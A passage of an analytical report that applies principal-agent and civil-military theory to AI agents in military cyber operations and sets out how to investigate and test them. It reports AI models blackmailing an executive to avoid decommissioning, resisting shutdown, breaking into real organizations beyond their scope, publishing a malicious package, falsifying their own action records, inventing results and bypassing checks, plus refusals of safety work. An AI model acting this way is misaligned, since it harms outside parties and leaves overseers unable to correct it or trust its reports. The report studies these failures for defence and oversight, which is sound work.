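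In their model, people are willing to do some work without a bonus, and they mind only how much they do in total, not how they divide it. Suppose the analyst will happily work eight hours a day, and the value of her day is the hours she spends closing alerts multiplied by the hours she spends looking for intruders who raise no alerts. Her commander can count the alerts she closes but can't measure how well she does the second task. On a fixed wage, she is willing to split her time as he asks, and four hours on each task gives a value of 16. If he adds even a tiny bonus for closing alerts, she earns more by spending all her time on them, and the value falls to zero. A larger bonus makes her work longer, but the value stays at zero.

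Holmström's lecture describes how Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' performance daily and paid them for selling more products to customers. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. OpenAI's agents similarly tried to satisfy the scorer instead of doing the work.

The measurement problem also applies to AI, because it comes from the gap between the measure and the principal's purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest using the same remedy. Engineers may need to reward a self-driving car less strongly for speed than they could, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving has some effect.

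A fixed wage works for the analyst because she already knows how to do a sensible day's work and doesn't mind doing it. An agent that learns only by reinforcement learns nothing from a reward that is the same whatever it does. A language model is closer to the analyst, because it has learned a good deal about sensible work from its training text. Weaker rewards on the measurable part of a job would probably preserve more of that learning but make the agent less skilled.

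### Soldiers who work or shirk

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied principal-agent theory to the US armed forces in *Armed Servants* (2003). *Agency Theory*, an article that assesses how the book applies to African democracies, explains that Feaver treats civilian leaders as the principal and the military as the agent. In his terms, the military is "working" when it diligently does what the civilians want and "shirking" when it doesn't.

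A general who energetically expands a war that the government wanted to limit is shirking, in Feaver's sense of the word. A misaligned AI agent may also work very hard at the wrong thing, so Feaver's soldier is a better comparison for it than an employee who cuts corners.

Feaver assumes that officers want honor, autonomy and policies that don't needlessly risk their lives. Whether they shirk depends on how far their preferences differ from the civilians' and whether they expect to be caught and punished. Earlier principal-agent models treated punishment as automatic, but generals with powerful friends may be hard to punish. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) examine two cases that they regard as clear insubordination. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but Colin Powell stayed on as chairman of the Joint Chiefs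 of Staff after helping to defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

Feaver also distinguishes doing the job from leaving civilians in charge. An army can carry out every order and still undermine its government's control over time. An AI agent could do the same by completing each mission but keeping the passwords it found, and a commander who counted only completed missions would miss this. CNAS calls this quiet power seeking, because the agent preserves its ability to act later without causing immediate harm.

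Scholars disagree about whether a principal should watch an agent closely or try to align the agent's preferences with its own, and Feaver draws on both approaches. The political scientist Samuel Huntington expected civilians to rely on officers' professionalism and leave military matters to them. In Feaver's account, as summarized in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, civilians habitually intruded into those matters during the Cold War. Armed forces will have to watch their AI agents, but developers can also change an agent's preferences directly, which no government can do with a general.

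### Reward and pay

When engineers "reward" an agent in training, the reward changes its parameters, so the behavior remains after the rewards stop, as it did in OpenAI's July evaluations. A bonus paid to a human analyst compensates her for extra effort but leaves her wants much as they were, so the extra effort stops when the bonus does.

An operator therefore can't expect to make a trained agent behave well by offering it points. The exception is an agent that has learned to seek high scores for their own sake. The promise of a score might motivate such an agent much as money motivates a person, and the July agents came close to this.

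Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, want engineers to make much more use of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information. These rules limit what can happen, and they assign payments and penalties so that people do best by doing what the designer wants. The limits work well on AI agents too, since an agent without access to a server can't delete it. Payments are harder to apply to AI agents. They work on people because almost everyone can use money, whatever else they want. An AI agent has no equivalent of money, so the designer would first have to know the agent's goal, and usually the problem is that the goal is unknown.

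A learned goal also has a different origin. The analyst wanted money and free time before she heard of the job, but an AI agent gets its goal from the same process that teaches it the task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI agent and its designer should in principle share the designer's goal. If they don't, the training went wrong somewhere, whereas the analyst's wish for more free time isn't a fault in her.

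This difference is smaller when a military buys a commercial model, whose goals come from its developer's training. The military is then like an employer choosing among applicants whose real preferences it can't see, and the seller knows more about the model than the military does. *Teaming Up with AI* adds that an AI system can inherit contradictory goals from different sources, so it may not have a single hidden preference.

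Soldiers have reason to behave well now because it can help their careers later. *More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021), a study of the US Air Force, describes greater autonomy as the reward that Feaver's model predicts for a military that works, and less autonomy as the punishment. ARCYBER's plan to reduce the guardrails as its agents learn looks similar, but wider permissions are no reward to an agent that only wants to do its assigned task. They matter most to an agent whose goal requires them, which gives it a reason to behave well until it gets them. A clean record is therefore weakest as evidence about the most dangerous agents. Ambitious officers present the same difficulty, but their colleagues have usually known them for years.

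Punishment deters people largely because they expect it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that people know they can face financial and criminal penalties for exceeding their authority, while software agents face none. A court-martial may deter soldiers who only hear about it. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is retraining, which tries to remove a tendency rather than make the agent afraid to act on it. An agent that could foresee its retraining might have a reason to prevent it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that expects people to rewrite its reward and withholds information to stop them.

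A learned tendency to put some people's instructions first roughly resembles loyalty. A soldier is loyal to people he knows, and he would probably notice if a stranger claimed to be his captain. An agent may learn a simpler rule, such as obeying any message it receives, which may be why some agents in July risked their own task for others.

The commander has one advantage with AI agents, which is that he can record every command they send and run the same agent from the same starting point a thousand times. He can't do this with an analyst. He can therefore find out what an agent did, but he may still not know why. Rauba and colleagues list what may stay hidden: information that an agent has read and not passed on, reasoning that it doesn't report, and the meaning of its parameters, which engineers can print out but can't easily interpret.

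### What the contract leaves out

Economists have long known that contracts can't cover everything. People fail to imagine some events, decide that others aren't worth writing terms for, or leave out terms that no court could check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each of these to a reason why rewards are incomplete, and conclude that such gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." Contracts between people still work fairly well despite their gaps.

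"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room before someone puts a vase in its path. The reward covers only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract also mentions only boxes walks around it. She knows she might have to pay for a broken vase, lose the job or damage her reputation, and she would feel guilty. Courts and customs add terms that neither side wrote down, and both sides rely on this when they sign.

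Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI agents will need a way to consult such outside rules. They doubt that engineers could list the rules and build them in, because the right action depends too much on the situation. For example, if a robot is carrying boxes of medical supplies to trauma patients, breaking a vase along the way doesn't matter, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred.

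In 2018, few AI systems had any knowledge of vases or guilt. Language models now contain a great deal of knowledge about both, so part of the gap has closed. But a human mover also has a stake in the outcome, which works together with the knowledge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often had the knowledge, but it influenced their actions too little.

The contract analogy also covers only one part of misalignment, the difference between what the operator wants and what someone writes down. It doesn't cover an agent like the one in the coin game, which learned to move to the right even though its reward was correct. The equivalent would be a perfectly drafted contract that somehow caused the mover to want something new, which better drafting can't fix.

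### A hundred soldiers and a hundred copies

An armed force can copy an AI agent as often as it likes, and this changes the risk even if each copy is as reliable as a soldier. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 1 percent chance of defecting, meaning acting against orders, and they all decide independently. The chance that all of them defect is negligible. But if 100 copies of an agent share a flaw that makes them defect in 1 percent of situations, and they all face the same situation, there is a 1 percent chance that they all defect together.

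| | 100 independent people | 100 copies with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defections | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody defects | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more defections | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

A commander who looked only at the average number of defections would see no difference between the people and the copies. The copies would usually look better, because 99 percent of the time none of them defects. Among 100 people, the chance that at least one defects is 63 percent, which may reveal a problem while it is still small, whereas the first sign of trouble with the copies may be all 100 defecting at once.

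Real copies won't all act alike, because they see different data and chance affects what they write. But this variation gives less protection than one might expect against many copies defecting at once. Suppose the flaw appears in 2 percent of situations and each copy then acts on it with a probability of one half. Among 100 copies, the average is still one defection, but the chance of ten or more rises to about 2 percent because the copies share a trigger, even if many ignore it.

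People don't act independently either. Units panic together, and soldiers mutiny or cover for one another, so the figure of 1 in 13 million is far too low. But soldiers usually have to talk to each other before they mutiny, and any of them might report it, while copies of a model with the same flaw can all act on it without communicating. Nearly all the July attackers ran on a single model, and they behaved very uniformly, but they had also been reading each other's messages, so it isn't clear how much of that uniformity came from their shared parameters.

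Copying also makes agents easier to test and correct, because what testers learn from one copy applies to the others under the same conditions, and a single correction can reach all of them. A force could also monitor its agents with a different company's model, which would be less likely to have the same flaws, though models trained on similar text may still fail in similar ways.

People's private interests also leave traces that security officers can look for. An insider threat is someone who misuses access an employer gave them, and the warning signs include debts, a grievance over a missed promotion or a secret contact abroad. An AI agent has no bank account and no grievances of this sort, and the closest thing it has to a personal history is its training record. CNAS concludes that for high-stakes deployments, armed forces need to know what happened in a model's training as well as how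 it performs in tests.

### Self-preservation as a means

One could object that an AI agent may come to behave as if it had private interests, whatever its goal. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to stay on, because an agent that has been switched off can't defend a network or pursue any other goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as survival, because they help with a wide range of goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

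Thorstad replies that an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, other things an AI agent has learned to value might outweigh its reason to stay on. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that an agent will resist shutdown only because staying on is useful. But it depends on the agent having learned those other values well enough for them to prevail, and poor training might fail to achieve that.

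An agent that preserves itself only as a means to its goal also differs from a soldier who wishes to live, because a soldier doesn't become willing to die when his replacement is equally good. Suppose an agent's only goal is to keep a network free of intruders, and it expects to succeed with a probability of 0.9 if it stays on. If its operators replace it with an agent that is just as good at the same job, the probability is still 0.9, so staying on gains it nothing. If the replacement would serve another purpose and the probability would fall to 0.2, staying on raises the probability by 0.7. Operators might therefore remove the motive for self-preservation by making sure that the work will continue and that the agent knows it will.

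*Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025, is the best-known experiment on this question. As CNAS describes it, they put leading models in simulated companies where the models could read employees' emails and send their own. The models faced either a threat of decommissioning or a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's directives. In one scenario, the models learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair, and they regularly blackmailed the executive to avoid being decommissioned.

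According to Rauba and colleagues, the misbehavior could be avoided only when a model faced neither a conflict of goals nor a threat to itself, so either one was enough to produce it. A model that misbehaves because of a conflict alone may simply be protecting its assigned goal. Misbehavior under a threat alone is more surprising, because a model whose only goal was the work had no reason to resist a replacement that would do it equally well. Perhaps the model expected the replacement to do worse, was playing the role of the threatened computer from many stories, or had learned something that works like a private interest in continuing to run. Rauba and colleagues favor this last explanation and write that language models acquire goals such as survival, but the blackmail alone doesn't establish it.

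Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers acknowledged that a real deployment was unlikely to combine so many cues pointing toward misconduct. CNAS replies that a failure in a contrived situation is still a failure and limits what a developer can promise about ordinary ones. Both points seem right. The experiment shows that models will sometimes engage in this misconduct, but a rate measured in such a scenario is weak evidence of how often it would happen on a military network. It would happen more often if an enemy knew the cues and could plant them.

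There is less evidence of self-preservation outside such experiments. CNAS reports that researchers have seen models try to copy themselves to outside systems without authorization and resist shutdown, and describes these behaviors as precursors of power seeking. The agents in the July attack did far more damage but showed little sign of trying to preserve themselves.

### Goals that soldiers learn

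The contrast between a soldier's private interests and an AI agent's learned goal is also too sharp because armed forces train people to want things. An officer with twenty years in the Navy cares about things that did not matter to her at 18. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article on American civil-military relations, argues that the four services interpret ambiguous policy through their own cultures. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians* examines the book in which Jeff Donnithorne developed this view. Donnithorne holds that professional officers act on the culture of their service and not on self-interest.

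The reviewer, the Army strategist Jim Golby, objects that a service's principles may be the wrong ones for the problem. He adds that senior officers do sometimes try to avoid missions they consider unwise, so Feaver's calculating soldier still exists. Golby's first objection could also apply to a trained system. A service that formed its culture in past wars may have learned goals that suited those wars but not the next one, much like the agent in the coin game.

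Military training starts with a person who already has a family, fears and a sense of right and wrong. These can limit the effect of a bad lesson, but most private interests also come from them. An agent trained from scratch in a simulator starts with nothing similar. A language model has something similar in what it learned from human writing, so in this respect it falls somewhere between the simulator agent and the recruit.

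People can also make bad decisions when no private interest is involved. *Regulating Autonomous Agents Facing Conflicting Objectives* discusses experiments with British military commanders, who have some freedom in their decisions. Experienced commanders usually chose as if they were maximizing expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by how likely they thought it was. But when the immediate mission conflicted with the wider campaign, their choices often stopped making sense by that standard, even though both objectives came from the army and neither was selfish.

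Conflicting goals made the commanders inconsistent, but led Anthropic's models to take purposeful steps such as blackmail. An army would need different safeguards for each, since a confused commander may welcome advice that a determined agent would ignore.

The British study shows mathematically that a distant superior with little information can predict which situations will cause trouble, provided she has a suitable model of how the commander weighs several objectives. Planners could use this result for both human commanders and AI agents. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent, for example, would face a conflict between objectives if it were ordered to disable a server that negotiators needed for a ceasefire. Planners who foresaw such a conflict could call a human commander before he acted. With an agent, they could also simulate the dilemma hundreds of times before the mission and see how often the agent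 stopped to ask for instructions.

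## Telling a wrong objective from a mistaken belief or an unclear order

After an agent does harm, planners have to work backwards from the act to its cause, which the act alone rarely reveals. In Australia, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files. An agent might do this for any of four reasons, all of which would leave the same line in an access log. It might have a wrong objective, pursuing any data that would complete its task, whether permitted or not. It might falsely believe that the files are public. Its instructions might be unclear, telling it to gather records without saying where to stop. Or it might lack skill and open the wrong files while looking for something else.

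Better information corrects a false belief, a clearer order corrects an unclear scope, and a more capable model may make fewer blunders, but none of these reliably corrects a wrong objective. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such cases, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a filter that holds destructive actions until a person approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

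### Questions that separate the causes

For any two of the causes, an investigator can ask a question whose answer depends on which one caused the behavior. Most of these questions are about what the agent would have done if one thing had been changed. As with "goal" earlier, "knowing" and "believing" here refer to whatever best predicts the agent's behavior.

| Possible causes | Question | If yes | If no |
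|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective or false belief | Would the agent have stopped had it known the target was real? | False belief | Wrong objective |
| Wrong objective or unclear scope | Would it have stopped had the order ruled the target out? | Unclear scope | Wrong objective |
| Wrong objective or lack of skill | Did the harmful act serve a result that the agent consistently seeks? | Wrong objective | Lack of skill |
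| False belief or unclear scope | Did the agent know what it was attacking? | Unclear scope | False belief |
| False belief or lack of skill | Given the true facts, would it have done the job properly? | False belief | Lack of skill |
| Unclear scope or lack of skill | Given an exact order, could it have carried it out? | Unclear scope | Lack of skill |

The second question is the least reliable, because an agent that respects only written limits has a different objective from its operators but would still stop if somebody wrote the limit down. The investigator therefore also has to ask whether a competent person would have needed to be told about the limit.

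*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses a simpler division. It counts a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm. By that test, the brigade's alert-silencing agent would have made a mistake if it didn't know its operators would object. This report calls the agent misaligned either way, because its learned goal is wrong. What the agent knows still matters for the remedy, since an agent that knows its operators would object may have a reason to hide what it does.

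Changing one thing at a time has explained several alarming cases. In one experiment, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, which showed that the original order had been unclear.

In another case, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some code, but the code was full of old errors that blocked its work. In 13 percent of runs, it got around the check, against its instructions. It did this less often when investigators reduced the number of errors. When they described the situation to the model as someone else's, it never advised leaving the errors alone. So the model understood the order and was avoiding work, though it did not try to steer reviewers away from what it had done.

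### A real company with the right name

Anthropic has published the most detailed attempt to answer such questions about real intrusions. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the tests, each of which gave the model a fictional scenario and a flag to capture on another machine.

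The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models therefore started with both a false statement of fact and an unclear scope.

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the false statement and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after much more work, it withdrew part of that assessment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed." The new evidence came largely from replays, in which researchers return to a moment in the record, change one detail and let the model continue many times.

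Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company when it found a real one with almost the same name. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. It had recognized that the company was real, and when questioned afterward, it said so 89 percent of the time. It also said 75 percent of the time that it had authorization, but when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that its actions weren't permitted.

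In unchanged replays, the model acted against the company about 69 percent of the time, usually only by reading data. Adding a record that showed a business several years old left the rate almost the same, at 67 percent. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

The model correctly believed the target was real, so a false belief about that can't explain its behavior. Unclear scope explains much more, since clear limits worked. But a human tester would have asked before touching a real company's customer records, and the model raised the question of permission in only 1.5 percent of replays. It seems to have aimed to find the flag within any stated limits, which is a narrower objective than Anthropic wanted.

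### A belief that suited the task

Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. To reach its fictional target, it published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

If that belief caused the attack, evidence against it should have stopped the attack. When the model saw stronger signs of a real network as it settled on its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent. It still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 percent of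 replays.

An agent with the right objective would take its doubts into account. Suppose, for illustration, that finding the flag is worth 1 to Anthropic and attacking a real company is worth −100. If p is the probability that the target is real, going ahead is worth 1 − 100p, so the model should do so only if p is below 1 percent. In one published exchange, the model put p at 5 percent. When asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to "1 to 2%" or less instead of stopping. With these values, even 1 to 2 percent would be too high, so a sincere belief that it was probably in a simulation would not have justified the attack.

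Other evidence suggests that the task influenced the belief. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run by itself, they took 79 percent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion in only 1 percent of its actions. Shortly after choosing its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world harm in about 88 percent of its answers on the subject. That share had fallen to about 15 percent by action 250 of 1,881, and it was close to zero when the package went out.

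Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and counts it as misalignment, along with what it calls recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm. But the behavior could instead reflect a lack of skill at reasoning over a very long task. A reminder of the permitted scope made the model stop 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time if it came three turns earlier. That looks like an agent losing track of its orders.

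Confusion probably explains part of the behavior. But a model that was only confused should also have sometimes mistaken simulated systems for real ones and stopped too soon. Nearly all the reported errors favored continuing. A goal of completing the task, with too little weight on harm to others, explains that pattern better than confusion does. It is unclear whether the model in some sense knew its statements were wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and its internal activity showed only weak signs that it was less confident than its statements implied.

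### One fault and several reactions

The case closest to a genuine false belief involved an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, the model found the internet and spent a long time checking whether it was real. The model wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica and broke into outsiders' systems. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name.

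In July Anthropic took some comfort from this ending. But the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays, which suggested that the ending was lucky. It never backed off when the researchers substituted a fictitious company, and always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. The model therefore did stop when it knew the target was real, but it could still have done a great deal of damage first. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 90 percent chance of stopping within 400 actions. If the chances aren't independent, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is right.

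This model was also biased. While deliberating, it took 31 percent of the evidence as a sign that the network was real, compared with 66 percent when a separate copy judged each piece in isolation. But it showed less of a tendency to pursue the flag regardless of the consequences. When replays let it end the task without a penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

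The January incident began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error, and it tried seven more times later in the run. In between, it broke into a third party's machine, took administrator access and read one person's private information. Lack of skill explains why the task became impossible, and the broken command explains why the run continued, but neither explains the break-in. The model described its targets as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its reasoning passages and never questioned whether it had permission. Unclear scope is therefore the most likely explanation, but it is not confirmed, because Anthropic has examined this incident in less depth than the others.

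Irregular's tests also led to incidents with Google's Gemini and a Meta model. A fault in a test environment can explain how an agent got the chance to do harm, but not what the agent did with it. The Claude models all had internet access that they had been told they lacked, yet they reacted quite differently from one another. To diagnose the Gemini and Meta cases in the same way, investigators need to see the exact wording of the prompts and run replays in which the target is plainly real or plainly off limits.

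Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so the misconfiguration in Irregular's tests can't fully explain the model's conduct.

The incidents disclosed later required much less skill. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article that cites Bloomberg, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip through a police website, claiming to remember a person who matched the description. The Philadelphia police made the incident public. Other Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic considers these cases less serious than the intrusions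 and says they had minimal consequences. The US government's new Super Intelligence Force spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

"Fraudulent" suggests an intention to deceive, which the false tip alone can't establish. Haiku 4.5 may have mistakenly believed the police form was a practice page, or it may have learned to submit every form, even one it knew was real. Anthropic's September assessment makes the mistaken belief plausible, at least as a habit from training. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior toward fake websites or applications as acceptable. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. But Haiku 4.5 is a different model, and the connection is only a guess until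 somebody replays the police case with the form clearly marked as real.

### Invented results in an espionage campaign

All these agents worked for their developers or for testers. In 2025, however, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 misused Claude Code in a live campaign. Anthropic reported that November that the operators had persuaded the model it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company. The agent then did most of the work of attacking about 30 organizations, but it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

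The agent's false belief about its employer helps to explain why it took part, but not why it invented results, because a legitimate security company would also want true ones. An unclear order doesn't explain the invented results either, since no ordinary reading of an order to steal passwords permits making them up. The remaining explanations are a lack of skill or a wrong objective.

Lack of skill is the best explanation of the agent's reported errors on the public evidence, though this diagnosis is provisional. Language models also invent facts in ordinary use, where a false answer gains them nothing. A wrong objective is still a serious possibility, because the reported errors all made the agent look more successful than it was, and an agent that had learned to look successful would exaggerate. But this pattern may partly reflect which errors people notice. Operators discover a false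 password as soon as they try it, but they have nothing to check when the agent overlooks a real one.

An experiment could test whether an agent that invented results had a goal of appearing successful. That goal would become the better explanation if the agent invented more results when the task was harder and nobody was checking, and fewer when it expected a check. If it invented just as many either way, it probably couldn't tell what it had found. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends looking for such patterns, because a single run may not distinguish a desire to appear successful from incompetence.

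The operators' intent was criminal, but the agent still diverged from it by falsely reporting success. A lawful commander using the same agent would have received the same false reports.

### What outside investigators need

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate an AI system's propensities after an incident. A propensity is how often a system does something when it is able to. One intrusion proves only that the system was able to intrude and did so once.

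The proposal, as summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, has two groups of questions for investigators to answer, one about the misbehavior itself and one about its origins. The first group covers which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, and how their reasoning developed. It also covers whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second group covers whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

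To answer the first group of questions, researchers need complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves in similar situations. To answer the second, they need to search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally, they would also retrain the model without parts of the data and see whether the behavior disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

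Wijk and colleagues' work at OpenAI fell far short of this. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the origins of the behavior. The team originally had two days on site. It returned twice after pointing out problems with the assembly and completeness of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI then supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

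The transcripts were also not fully reliable, because in more than 7 percent of them agents had deliberately falsified the record of some of their own actions. The falsifications the team found were all small tests and easy to notice, but an investigator who relied on transcripts alone could miss a more skillful one.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the team's private report had more than 100. Outside readers can check only a small part of the evidence, though Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting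 and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Anthropic has also agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can test its analysis. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications had no report on these incidents. METR did publish a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerned the use of AI in Anthropic's own research and was separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

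The evidence so far about the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning comes from its developer, Anthropic, which searched the training data and found no single cause. Mild forms appeared in 3.4 percent of training episodes early on and 2.0 percent late in training, which suggests that the rewards weren't strengthening them. Anthropic used AI models to classify the episodes and couldn't verify every result by hand. An outside team could check whether a different definition of biased reasoning gives the same trend.

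Armed forces would find replays harder. Investigators need the agent's full message history and a copy of the files as they stood at the time, and they can't restore an outside system that has since changed. Anthropic had a Claude model imitate such systems' responses, which may have affected how the tested models behaved. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent would work on an enemy's network, which the Army could not copy beforehand or return to afterwards. Project Griffin requires a log of every action, so the Army could see what an agent did on the Army's own network. To find out why, it would also have to keep the exact version of the model, the model's instructions and everything the model had read before it acted.

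## Measuring divergence by tests of behavior

Replays can explain an incident after it happens, but a commander needs to know before a mission how often an agent is likely to act outside its scope. Testers therefore have to put the agent in situations where the right objective and a wrong one lead to different actions, and count how often it takes each action.

Tests of behavior measure an agent's propensities, whereas most published scores measure capability. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had told the models to attack this network, so the result doesn't show whether they would attack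 one that was off limits. Capability still matters, because an agent may have followed the rules only because it lacked the skill to break them, and a more skilled version with the same objective could break them.

Asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for testing its behavior. Anthropic asked the internal research model from its July disclosure whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

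### Two routes to the same result

A test can distinguish between an agent's possible objectives by offering it two ways to succeed, one inside its scope and one outside. For example, an agent might recover stolen files from servers that intruders use. On a practice network, testers put a file on an intruder's server, where a skilled agent needs about 40 steps to get it. They put a second copy on a poorly protected hospital machine nearby, where getting it takes five steps. The order permits the agent to enter the intruder's server but forbids it to enter the hospital machine.

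The hospital machine helps testers distinguish between objectives that involve getting the file, which would all lead to the same behavior without it. Testers learn more by changing the setup and watching how the agent's choice changes.

| Change to the test | Agent that wants the file without harming outsiders | Agent that wants the file within the written rules | Agent that wants the file by any route | Agent that wants a passing grade |
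|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule about the hospital | Still avoids the hospital | Starts using the hospital | No change | Uses whichever route the grader accepts |
| Make the permitted route much harder | Fails more often | Fails more often | Uses the hospital more often | Uses the hospital more often if the grader accepts it |
| Have the grader check the route | No change | No change | No change | Avoids the hospital or tries to fool the grader |
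| Tell the agent that nobody will grade the run | No change | No change | No change | Stops trying to get the file |

Real agents will rarely fit one column exactly, since training can give them a mixture of these goals. The testers should change one thing at a time. If they made the mission harder and deleted the rule in the same version, either change could have caused a rise in violations.

Changing one feature at a time can miss interactions between features. A written rule might cut violations from 4 percent to zero on easy missions but only from 40 to 30 percent on hard ones. Testers who tried the rule only on easy missions would think they had solved the problem. To avoid this mistake, they need to test every combination of difficulty, rule and grader, which makes eight versions if each has two settings. The July attack on Hugging Face came from one such combination, in which many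 of the agents knew their limits but had tasks they couldn't complete.

Tests should pay particular attention to how agents handle difficult missions. *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (Tucker, 2026), published by Defense One, describes an experiment in which agents given difficult missions forged identities, escaped their sandboxes and tried to cover it up. The hardest version of any mission has no permitted solution, and the agent should respond by reporting failure. Anthropic admits that before its incidents it had never tested a cyber exercise that combined a mission like this with mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one to its pre-release tests.

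### What to count

The basic measure is the violation rate, the share of runs in which the agent leaves its scope at least once. Testers should count attempts separately from successes, because better defenses at an out-of-scope hospital would lower the success rate without changing what the agent tried to do.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no case of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part. Refusing isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it accepted the work. If an agent refuses 60 of 100 missions and violates its scope in 4 others, its violation rate is 4 percent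 of all runs but 10 percent of the runs it accepted.

Violation rates also depend on how long each run lasts. An agent with a constant 0.5 percent chance per hour of leaving its scope would do so in about 1 percent of two-hour tests and about 30 percent of three-day missions. The hourly chance may well rise as the agent runs out of permitted ideas, which would make short tests even more misleading. In AISI's test of the defended network, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so it wouldn't be fair to compare the two models by violations per run.

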